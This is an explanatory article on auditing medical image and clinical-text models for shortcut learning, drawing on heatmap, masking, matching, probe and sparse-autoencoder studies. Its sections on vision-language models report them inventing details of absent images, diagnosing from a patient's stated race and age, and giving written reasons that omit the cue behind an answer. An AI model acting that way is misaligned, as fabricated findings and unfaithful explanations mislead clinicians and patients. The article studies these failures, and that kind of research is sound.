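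Two radiologists rated heatmaps in a study of 124 cases. MAIRA-2's heatmaps had the best overlap with the marked regions, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma's. The researchers suggest that broader heatmaps may be more useful to radiologists because they also examine the tissue around a lesion. Overlap shows whether a heatmap is in the right place and the ratings show whether it looks sensible, but neither shows what the network relies on. A network that relies on a spurious feature could do well on both if its heatmap follows a template.

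### What a heatmap entitles an auditor to believe

How much a heatmap should change an auditor's mind depends on how often it would look the same if the network were sound. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a network relies on a corner mark. Suppose also that the chosen method highlights such a mark in 90% of networks that rely on it and 40% of those that do not. (These rates are invented.) If the heatmap highlights the mark, the probability of reliance becomes

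(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36

If it does not, the probability falls to 0.04. A clean heatmap can be quite reassuring about a visible mark that the auditor has thought of.

For something like a blur, the rates might be 20% and 10%. A clean heatmap then lowers the probability only from 0.20 to 0.18, which hardly justifies the effort. An auditor can estimate the real rates by adding several kinds of artifact to the hospital's own images and training a few networks with and without them, but can't do this for a feature nobody has imagined. A clean heatmap is therefore good evidence only against the kinds of feature that the method has been shown to find in images containing them.

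A suspicious heatmap is more useful because it gives the auditor something specific to test. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model and found that 31 missed the disease, mostly by highlighting pacemaker leads and other hardware. The model may have learned that patients with pacemakers are sicker, or the heatmaps may have highlighted the leads because metal is bright. The auditor can check by erasing the lead from the image and rerunning the model.

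## Testing reliance by changing inputs and test populations

An auditor can directly test whether a model relies on a pacemaker lead by erasing the lead from an image and rerunning the model. If nothing else in the image changed and the predicted risk falls, the model relied on the lead for that patient. An auditor can also keep the images unchanged and change the test population, for example by comparing only patients who have pacemakers. Editing an image isolates one feature, but the result may be unlike any of the training images. Changing the population uses only real images, but the new patients usually differ from the original ones in more than the suspected feature.

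### Adding and removing a mark

The effect of pasting a hospital's mark onto a scan can differ between patients. In the first attribution example, the mark raised the predicted risk by 0.5 in patients without a lesion and by 0.6 in patients with one. The average rise depends on the proportion of patients with a lesion, so it is better to report the two groups separately.

Pasting anything into a corner might change the output, so the auditor should also paste in a plain patch of the same size and brightness. If the patch raises the predicted risk by 0.05 and the mark raises it by 0.50, the network is responding to the mark itself. If the patch instead raises it by 0.45, the network responds to almost any bright object in that corner, which needs a different repair.

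Unlike this test, masking doesn't require the auditor to suspect a particular spurious feature in advance, because the auditor only has to know where in the image the disease should be visible.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, made five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. One version was the full image. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle that covered much of the chest. The last two kept only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle. They trained networks on each version to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lung).

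All the networks did well on images masked like their training images. For effusion, the AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 across the five versions. The lowest score for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia with the whole rectangle missing. A logistic regression using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so those three variables do not explain the result. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of the images without lungs found 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart, where the heart was still visible.

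This result shows that a network can predict the diagnosis from regions outside the lungs. A network trained on full images might still rely on the lungs, so the researchers also tested the full-image networks on the masked images. For every condition, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, they performed near or below chance for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

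The networks' success without the lungs is stronger evidence about what they rely on than their failure with only the lungs. These networks had never seen lungs on a black background, and the unfamiliar background may have caused part of the failure. Networks trained on such images performed well on them, so the lungs contain enough information. Unfamiliar images can easily make a network perform worse, but there's no general reason they should make it rank sick patients above healthy ones.

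However, the mask itself can reveal the diagnosis. Software drew each outline around the patient's own lungs, so fluid squeezing a lung would leave a smaller black area. The rectangular mask hides the outline, but its size still varies. The area around the lungs also contains legitimate evidence, including the heart and sometimes part of an effusion. The pneumonia result is more suspicious. As the researchers enlarged the masks step by step, the AUROC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the image was completely black.

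### Why the glaucoma result gave no warning

The same study applied the masks to 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre. Each network in the table was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUROC for glaucoma |
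|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

These figures would reassure an auditor, because the networks perform best when the disc is visible and close to chance when it isn't.

But a large disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, so Sourget and colleagues tested whether the networks treated it as one. They enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs and left the healthy ones unchanged. At the smallest enlargement they tried, the AUROC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. Masking had not revealed the problem because the spurious feature is in the same place as the disease, so a mask hides or shows the disc's size and the cup together.

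The enlargement changed the edge of the mask, which an ordinary photograph doesn't have, so its results are most informative about the network trained on cut-out discs. A cleaner test of the full-image network would enlarge the disc and cup together, keeping their ratio the same. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that uses it could do worse for groups that are rare in the training data.

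### Generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual image shows the same patient with one thing changed. Generative models can fill the edited region with plausible tissue instead of a black rectangle, so the image looks much less unnatural. Sourget and colleagues describe two methods based on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. One edits only an area that software selects. The other, RadEdit, takes a written instruction and two masks, one for the area to change and one for the area to keep.

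The second mask guards against unintended edits, which can occur because the generator also learns from collected data. If chest drains usually accompany a pneumothorax in its training images, an instruction to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well, and then nobody can tell which removal changed the prediction. The auditor should subtract the edited image from the original to see everything that changed. It also helps to run an edit that should have no effect, such as regenerating a patch of healthy tissue as healthy tissue. If the prediction still changes, the network is reacting to traces of the generator.

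### Matching hip fracture patients

Some features, such as a scanner's effect on an X-ray, are too diffuse to edit out. An auditor can instead choose test patients so that the scanner no longer predicts the disease.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) compared models on 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. The image model had an AUROC of 0.78. A model that used only information about how the hospital handled the patient, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was urgent, reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

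For the matched tests, the researchers kept all 207 test images with a fracture and paired each with an image without one. They matched the pairs as closely as possible on a list of variables, and added variables to the list for each successive test.

| How they chose the partners | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
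| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

This model would have passed an audit that matched only on age and sex, as many do. With matching on the full list, its confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58, so it may have had no ability to detect fractures. A network that could detect fractures should still rank some of these pairs correctly, unless the matching had somehow left only fractures that don't show on an X-ray.

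The result is less surprising given how the researchers built the model. They shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and compressed the output to ten numbers before fitting a regression. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers among the recorded variables. The training set also had only 572 images with fractures. The study demonstrates matching well, but it is weak evidence of how often hip fracture networks fail this way.

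Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip fracture network that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Gale and colleagues had more fractures to train on, cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer recorded variables to match on, so the test could have missed some reliance, although an AUROC of 0.99 leaves little room for it.

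### Tumour grade and the trouble with subgroups

In stratifying, a simpler version of matching, the auditor splits the test patients by a suspected variable and calculates the AUROC or accuracy within each group. Researchers at the University of Warwick did this for networks that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images, using more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports that accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers. For some tasks the networks scored just over 80%, while predictions from the tumour's grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already assign this grade from how abnormal the cells look.

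The researchers conclude that the networks depend on shortcuts. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair. A network might detect the tissue changes that go with MSI and do badly on tumours that have only one of the two.

A fall within subgroups doesn't prove this, though it may well be right. Suppose a mutation changes the tissue, and a network uses only this change, which it measures on a scale from 1 to 4. Pathologists look at the same tissue and call a tumour high-grade if the change is 3 or 4.

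| Tissue change | Grade | Tumours with the mutation | Tumours without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | Low | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | High | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | High | 40 | 10 |

Over all 200 tumours, the network's AUROC is 0.75, close to the 0.70 for grade alone. Among high-grade tumours and among low-grade tumours, the network's AUROC is only 0.62, so it loses about half its advantage over chance within each group. This happens even though the network relies only on a tissue change caused by the mutation. Splitting the tumours by grade also splits them by that tissue change, which leaves less variation for the network to use.

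A network that detected grade but not the mutation would produce a similar pattern, though its performance would fall to 0.5 within each group if it used only grade. To separate these explanations, an auditor can look at patients who have the disease without the suspected feature, or the feature without the disease. If a BRAF network relies on signs of MSI, then among tumours without the mutation, it should give much higher scores to those with MSI. Higher scores would not prove this reliance, because MSI tumours could resemble BRAF tumours for other reasons.

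The comparison with grade is valuable whatever the network relies on, because a hospital that already has the grade for free needs to know how useful the other five percentage points are.

### A shortcut that two hospitals share

External validation replaces the entire test population, and developers often treat it as the final test. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined its limits in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early COVID-19 networks learned from collections in which images of infected and uninfected patients came from different places, so almost any trace of the source predicted the disease. The networks did extremely well on held-out images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. The researchers found evidence that the networks used markings at the edge of the image, among other things.

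In that case external testing did reveal the problem. But DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a network can keep a good score at a new hospital because the same shortcut works there. For example, two hospitals might both X-ray their sickest patients lying down, so that at each, 80% of patients with COVID-19 and 20% of other patients are lying down. A network that detects only the position would have an AUROC of 0.80 at both, and its developer would report no drop in performance. At a third hospital, where half of each group is lying down, its AUROC would be 0.5.

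The test therefore depends on whether the link between the feature and the disease differs at the new site, which distance alone doesn't guarantee. An auditor can often check this in advance from the metadata. If the link holds at every available hospital, the auditor can break it by matching patients on position within one hospital.

### Turning the encoding of age up and down

Reliance on age is harder to test than reliance on position. Age leaves traces throughout a scan, so an auditor cannot edit it out, and it is also a real cause of disease, so not every use of it is spurious. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes varying how strongly the network encodes age and measuring how its errors change.

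The network has shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. During training, the shared layers follow the gradient of

L_disease + λ × L_age

where each L is the error on that task. With λ = 0, the age output has no influence on the shared layers. A positive λ makes them represent age more clearly, and a negative λ pushes age information out. The researchers train many copies with different values of λ. For each copy they measure how well a probe can predict age from the shared layers, and how unequally the disease output performs across ages.

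In an invented example, the probe's average error in predicting age is 12, 9 and 6 years in three copies of the network, and the gap in sensitivity between old and young patients is 2, 5 and 9 percentage points. The gap grows as the network encodes age more strongly, which suggests that the network uses age as a shortcut. If the gap were 5 points in all three copies, the cause would probably lie elsewhere, perhaps in poorer labels for one age group. Brown and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays and skin photographs, and in some cases the unequal performance did not come from a shortcut.

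The sex probe in the OSCAR experiments failed because sex was about equally recoverable from both networks. Here the auditor changes how recoverable the attribute is and looks at the effect. This requires a lot of retraining, and the result describes a training procedure, so it can't rule out shortcut use in a finished network whose weights the auditor cannot change. A strongly negative λ may also shrink the gap by making the network worse for everyone, so the overall AUROC should be reported with each result. The test would also miss a shortcut that harms all ages equally, because it would create no gap.

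### Swapping the X-ray under the same question

A vision-language model can rely on the wording of the question instead of the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tests for this by keeping the question fixed and replacing the patient's X-ray with another patient's. In one swap the correct answer stays the same, and in the other it reverses. A model that read every X-ray correctly would keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

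| Model | Correct answers changed, same-answer X-ray | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often with one image swap as with the other, so they did not depend on whether the finding was present. The other three models used the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the X-ray no longer supported those answers.

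Some questions were very easy to answer without an image. In 452 of them the finding was always present, and a version of MedGemma that received only text scored 91.8% on these.

The swap test shows that an answer depends on the image, but the model could be using a spurious feature, such as a portable scanner's mark, instead of the lungs. The researchers partly checked for this by repeating the comparison on swaps where the X-ray beam came from the same direction, and the three models still followed the finding.

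Other substitute inputs remove different information. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replace the original images with blank, pixel-shuffled or similar-looking ones, or leave them out. Shuffling the pixels keeps the overall brightness but destroys the anatomy, so a model that still gives the same answers may be using brightness or ignoring the image.

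Masking can also test reliance in medical vision-language models (VLMs). *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) hid the main lesion in 200 skin photographs. MedGemma-4B still offered a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually a common skin cancer. When told to describe the image before deciding, it declined to diagnose in 72%.

### No image at all

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models they tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer ones. On average, each model produced what the researchers call a mirage more than 60% of the time, describing details of the non-existent image without any sign of doubt.

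They also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. A small text-only model was then trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. It beat all the large models and the radiologists on held-out questions, so a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that a model uses the images.

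A model's accuracy without the image is limited evidence of how it answers with the image. It may read the X-ray when it has one and otherwise rely on the wording, just as a clinical network can switch between redundant inputs. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing examinations, sorts questions into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. Hulu-Med 14B answered 8.7% of the questions correctly only with the image and 9.7% only without it. Its total accuracy therefore differed by just one percentage point, although removing the image changed whether the answer was right on 18.4% of the questions. When the model was right both times, its answer with the image could have come from either the image or the wording.

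A correct answer without an image is not always a fault. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, now an old model, diagnosed a harmless skin growth without the photographs because the question already described its typical features.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Guessing among five answer options would give about 20%. The lower score suggests that the deletion itself reduces accuracy, because it removes questions that models guessed correctly and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. The cleaned benchmark can help compare models, as Asadi and colleagues say, but the 15.4% score does not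 measure how well GPT-5.1 interprets images.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for this behavior that amounts to shortcut learning. A model that ignores the image can reach almost as low a training error as one that uses it. The training data also never include a question whose image is missing, so the model isn't trained to object when one is.

### Diagnoses from a description of the patient

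When the image is missing, other words in the request can determine the diagnosis. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, sent Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11,700 requests with text stating that one image was attached, though none was. Most began with a short description such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." The model had to fill in a form but could leave the diagnosis field empty. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, gives the overall rate of invented diagnoses as 18%, but the rate varied greatly. The table shows the most common diagnosis and how often it appeared in 100 requests.

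| Request | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin mole, no description | None | Harmless mole, 16 |
| Skin mole, white man aged 65 | Melanoma, 94 | Melanoma, 40 |
| Chest X-ray, white man aged 32 | None | Pneumothorax, 54 |
| Chest X-ray, Black man aged 32 | Sarcoidosis, 43 | Sarcoidosis, 77 |

Gemini almost always declined. Rewording the rest of the request changed the answers far less than changing the description did, so the effect is not just random variation. However, it can depend on a single word. When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude went from answering "melanoma" 94 times to refusing 100 times, while GPT-5.4's answers in a similar test barely changed. An auditor who tries only one wording could easily miss the problem.

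Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs) is more common in Black Americans. Vohra points out that the experiment can't separate prejudice from a reasonable estimate of prevalence. The experiment also can't show that a stated race would outweigh a real X-ray. To test that, the auditor has to attach the X-ray and change only the description.

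Vohra's follow-up audit, "Absent-Byte Diagnoses", examines the software around the model. Distractify's *Siddharth Vohra*, a somewhat promotional article, says the audit covered five hosted models but names only GPT-5.4. When requests indicated that a missing image was attached, the models filled in a diagnosis in 617 of 3,000 calls, compared with none of 19,350 when requests stated plainly that there was no image. This suggests a simple safeguard in which the software that sends the request checks that the image is there, without asking the model.

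### Do the written reasons mention the cue?

These models also explain themselves, and it would save a lot of work if the explanation named whatever had changed the answer. The way to find out is to change one cue, keep the cases where the answer changes, and read the reasons:

disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reason mentions the cue) / (all changed answers)

Suppose adding a patient's race changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasons given for 10 of those 40 mention race, so the disclosure rate is 25%. The auditor should also send the original request twice, because answers vary from run to run. If 5 answers change between those two runs, then about 5 of the 40 changes probably had nothing to do with race.

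The missing-image studies come close to this test but don't quite carry it out. Asadi and colleagues report that models without an image often described one that would have justified their answer, in the same way they described real images, and didn't mention the shortcuts behind the answer. Asadi and colleagues don't say how often this happened. Vohra quotes an opposite case in which Claude wrote that it suspected sarcoidosis "based on demographics and classic pattern." Because that reason is honest, a reader would know at once to distrust the diagnosis.

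Of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, 62 included a warning in the written reasoning that the image was missing but still named melanoma in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that copied only that field would lose the warning, and an auditor who read only the reasoning would wrongly count those 62 answers as refusals. None of GPT-5.4's 77 sarcoidosis answers for the young Black man included such a warning. Vohra has published the raw responses, so somebody could count how many of those 77 answers mention the patient's race in their reasoning.

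## Looking for spurious features inside the network

Some spurious features are spread across the whole input. A hospital's note template affects headings, line breaks and wording throughout a document, and a scanner's texture covers every pixel of an image. A heatmap cannot show where such a feature is, and an auditor cannot easily remove it. But the network may represent it as a simple pattern in its activations, the numbers that its units output for one patient. An auditor who finds the pattern can look up the notes or images for which it is strongest, and these may be enough to identify the feature.

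A pattern in the activations shows only that the feature is present inside the network. To test whether the network relies on it, the auditor has to change the pattern, run the remaining layers and see whether the prediction changes.

### Probes on each layer

A layer probe is usually a linear model that predicts something, such as the scanner or the diagnosis, from one layer's activations averaged over the image. The auditor freezes the clinical network and trains only the probes. Comparing probes across layers shows where the scanner is recoverable and how early in the network the diagnosis becomes easy to predict.

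*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* describes an experiment that used diagnosis probes to measure confidence at each layer, calculated as the average of |p − 0.5|, where p is the probe's predicted probability. The researchers trained one network to detect pneumothorax on ordinary X-rays and others on X-rays with an artificial feature that always accompanied the disease. Noise spread over the whole image raised confidence far above the ordinary network's in the earliest layers, while a small square raised it mainly in later layers, probably because a network needs more steps to recognise an object than a texture.

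Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for the same signs with real features. They attached 17 probes to the image part of MedCLIP, a network trained on X-rays and medical text, and trained the probes to predict pneumothorax on the NIH collection. The probes' confidence stayed low until the 13th of 16 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a chest drain.

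That fits a localised shortcut, but the evidence is thin. The study had no comparison network without the shortcut, and a collapsed lung might also become recognisable only in late layers. The final probe's AUROC was only slightly higher for patients with drains (0.840) than for those without (0.812). Software had supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed an unlabelled drain. The probes learned the diagnosis from the NIH images, so any shortcut may also be in the probes rather than in MedCLIP.

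### Comparing a probe with the clinical output

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis (2025)* proposes a way to get from recoverable to used without changing any images. Its main example is a network that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A probe on the last layer predicted the scanner with an AUROC of 0.914. If the network relied on the scanner, the researchers reasoned, the weights of its output should resemble the weights of the probe. They measured the resemblance with cosine similarity:

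cos(w, m) = (w · m) / (‖w‖ ‖m‖)

Here w holds the output's weights and m holds the probe's, after a step that keeps only the main directions in which the activations vary. A value near 0 means the two sets of weights are unrelated. The values for the scanner were consistently low. The researchers then discarded images until most pictures of each body part came from one scanner. The similarity rose, especially in a network they had also trained to predict the scanner.

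They also examined a model that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights were moderately similar to those of the probe for cervical length, the standard clinical sign of risk, and only weakly similar to those of the probe for the scanner. They were strongly similar to those of the birth weight probe, but that probe had an AUROC of just 0.61, so its weights were not very informative.

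A change of scanner can alter a model's clinical output even when the output has low similarity to a scanner probe, so the paper goes too far in saying that low similarity rules out a shortcut as the reason a model fails on a new scanner. Suppose a change of scanner adds 1 to each of two independent units, and the second unit has twice the standard deviation between patients for other reasons. The best linear probe gives more weight to the steadier unit, with weights of 1 and 0.25. A clinical output with weights of 1 and −4 has a cosine similarity of 0 with this probe, yet changing the scanner lowers its score by 3. Shifting the activations by the average difference between scanners and recalculating the output is a safer test.

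A hospital may want to audit a general-purpose image network before anyone builds a clinical model on it. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, collected 20 detection methods for this purpose and benchmarked the 13 that need only the embedding, the list of numbers that the network produces for each image. The methods look for information about an attribute A that remains in the embedding E once the diagnosis Y is known:

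I(E; A | Y) > 0

where I is mutual information. Three of the 13 methods raised an alarm on every artificial dataset with nothing planted in it. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, six to eight of the 13 detected the patient's sex in each of seven networks. Without the three faulty methods, the count was three to five out of ten. The pattern of alarms for age was identical to the pattern for race in every network, so the yes-or-no thresholds probably hide real differences. Even unanimous alarms would show only presence, because no diagnosis depends on the embedding until someone adds a clinical output to it.

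### Prediction depth

An auditor can also look for predictions that the network reaches in suspiciously early layers. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced prediction depth in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* as a measure of how much computation an input needs. At each layer, software finds the training images with the most similar activations and takes a vote among their diagnoses. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every vote matches the network's final prediction. If the votes in a six-layer network are healthy, sick, healthy, sick, sick and sick, and the final prediction is sick, the depth is 4.

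Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, combined prediction depth with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) × log[P(i) / Q(i)]

These two measures could identify the layers in which a shortcut appeared, for several shortcuts, network designs and datasets. A shortcut's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the network relied on it.

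Prediction depth is useful when nobody suspects a particular feature, because an auditor can use it to pick out images that are hard for radiologists but that the network classifies in its first layers. A low depth alone is weak evidence of a spurious feature, since a large, obvious effusion may also be easy to classify. The auditor should remove whatever these images have in common and calculate the depth again. If the depth rises from 2 to 5 and the prediction stays the same, the feature made the image easier to classify but was not necessary for the prediction.

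Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) test a shortcut's effect on each layer more directly. They train networks on clean and skewed data and calculate how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy. Their experiments used everyday photographs, and auditors of clinical models seldom have a clean dataset for comparison.

### Concept directions

TCAV, which Adebayo and colleagues tested on hospital tags, relies on a direction v in a layer's activations, called a concept activation vector. For a chest drain, v consists of the weights of a linear probe that separates images with drains from images without. The sensitivity of the score s for one patient is then

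S = ∇s(h) · v

where h is the patient's activations and ∇s(h) is the gradient of the score with respect to them. The TCAV score is the share of patients with the disease for whom S is positive. It needs a comparison with directions from random sets of images, because some random directions also raise the score.

An alternative is the difference of means:

v = mean(h | drain) − mean(h | no drain)

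As in the scanner example, the two directions can differ because a probe finds a combination of activations that detects the drain well, while the difference of means shows how activations change when a drain is present. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared the two by training classifiers on bird photographs whose background always matched the type of bird, with a penalty for relying on the background direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 90% when that direction came from the difference of means and about 80% when it came from a probe.

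To test reliance in a finished network, the auditor scales v to length 1, removes the activations' component along it and runs the later layers:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

If the prediction changes, the network relied on something along that direction, but if it doesn't, the feature may remain in another form. Fel and colleagues showed this by training an image network while a method called LEACE removed all differences in average activation between land and water backgrounds at one layer. A new linear probe at that layer then detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a small nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. When removing a direction doesn't change the prediction, an auditor should therefore train a nonlinear probe before concluding that the feature was gone and the network didn't need it.

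### An attention head and the text in the corner

An auditor can examine a transformer's attention heads one at a time. Each layer contains several heads, each with its own attention weights over the patches of the image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched the 144 heads of ViT-Base/16, a network trained on everyday photographs, for one that concentrated on text in chest X-rays.

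The researchers found a candidate attention head in the eighth layer. On the first X-ray they examined, it placed 34.6% of its attention on one of 196 patches, which contained text in the top left corner. In 123 of 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, its average attention in that corner was more than twice its average in the centre of the image. The researchers then painted over the corner with plausible tissue. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77 (a factor of 0.99). This is good evidence that the head responds to the text or its contrast.

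The tests found no evidence of reliance. Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a version of the network fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays and counted the predictions that changed.

| Heads disabled | Images where the head favoured the corner | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| The eighth-layer head | 4.9% changed | 5.2% changed |
| That head and two others | 9.8% changed | 11.7% changed |

They conclude that many components carry the same information, so removing a few makes no difference, and that tests of the output cannot detect the problem. Redundancy is possible, but the table would look the same if the classifier ignored the text. The two extra heads were chosen because their attention was concentrated, and no one had shown that they followed text. The head also behaved this way in a network that had never learned to diagnose anything, so the behavior cannot have developed because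 text predicts disease.

Painting over the text and rerunning the finished classifier could show whether it relies on the text, however many heads carry the information. The researchers used the painted images only to measure attention. Their fine-tuning experiment does show that the attention pattern can persist. After they retrained all layers on 200 X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images.

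### CAST: a dictionary for clinical notes

All these methods except prediction depth start from a feature or component that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates instead. For the activations h of one token, it calculates

z = TopK(encoder(h)), ĥ = Σ_j z_j d_j

where z_j is the activity of feature j, d_j is that feature's direction, and TopK sets all but the k largest activities to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h.

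Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, built a method called CAST around such dictionaries. The task was to predict from an intensive care patient's discharge note whether the patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The data contained 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, about 1,830 of them from patients who died. CAST works in five steps:

1. Train a dictionary of 8,192 features on the activations that a medical language network produces for 200,000 notes, with 64 features active per token.
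2. Show another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the ten passages in which each feature is most active. It describes the feature, assigns a category and judges whether the feature is related to death. Repeat this three times.
3. Mark a feature as an artifact only if all three runs call it a trace of formatting or anonymisation and unrelated to death.
4. Subtract the artifacts from the activations and train the later layers on the result.
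5. Calculate how much each remaining feature contributes to each prediction.

The marked features included line breaks, semicolons, "(x) yes" boxes and the placeholders that replace names and dates in the database. The subtraction in step 4 is

h̃ = h − Σ_{j in artifacts} z_j d_j

If a token's activations are (3, 2) and a line-break feature has activity 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), the corrected activations are (3, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.4). Whatever the dictionary did not reconstruct stays in h̃, including any medical information and any spurious features.

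Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the identified artifacts from the text beforehand. Two other baselines also used the dictionary. SAE-Probe predicts death from the features alone, and Self-Regul penalises a simple classifier for using artifact features. The table gives AUROCs for two networks, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, with the dictionary at layer 8 or 11.

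| Method | ClinicalBERT, 11 | ClinicalBERT, 8 | Longformer, 11 | Longformer, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.832 | 0.825 | 0.867 | 0.856 |
| Artifacts deleted from text | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.857 | 0.837 |
| Self-Regul | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| SAE-Probe | 0.827 | 0.797 | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| CAST | 0.858 | 0.843 | 0.874 | 0.852 |

CAST has the highest AUROC in three of the four columns, but deleting the artifacts from the text does almost as well in the first column. With a second type of dictionary, CAST scored between 0.838 and 0.864. Across both dictionary types, it had a significantly higher AUROC than ordinary fine-tuning in four of eight comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may come from the random starting point.

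The comparison with general-purpose models uses F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of deaths found. GPT-4, now a very old model, scored 0.324 without training on the task, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.195. The best CAST model scored 0.323 at the standard threshold.

CAST also lowered the Brier score in seven of the eight comparisons, but its best score, 0.051, is still poor. About 3.6% of the test patients died, so predicting a 3.6% risk for every patient would give a score of 0.035. Training counted each death about 27 times as heavily as each survival, which pushes all the predicted risks up.

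It is less clear that CAST removed a shortcut. A spurious feature predicts the outcome in the collected data, so suppressing one should usually lower the AUROC on patients from the same hospital. With CAST, the AUROC mostly rose. The artifact features may have been noise that the ordinary networks had overfitted to, which is worth fixing but is a different problem. In a useful control, Mu and Chen found that blocking artifact features improved predictions, while blocking the same number of death-related features made them worse. A test at a hospital with different templates would be more informative, since their second dataset, MIMIC-III, comes from the same Boston hospital as the first.

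### Attributing predictions to features, and trusting the labels

After training, CAST gives each feature an attribution for each patient:

A_j = Σ_t z_tj × (∇_t s · d_j)

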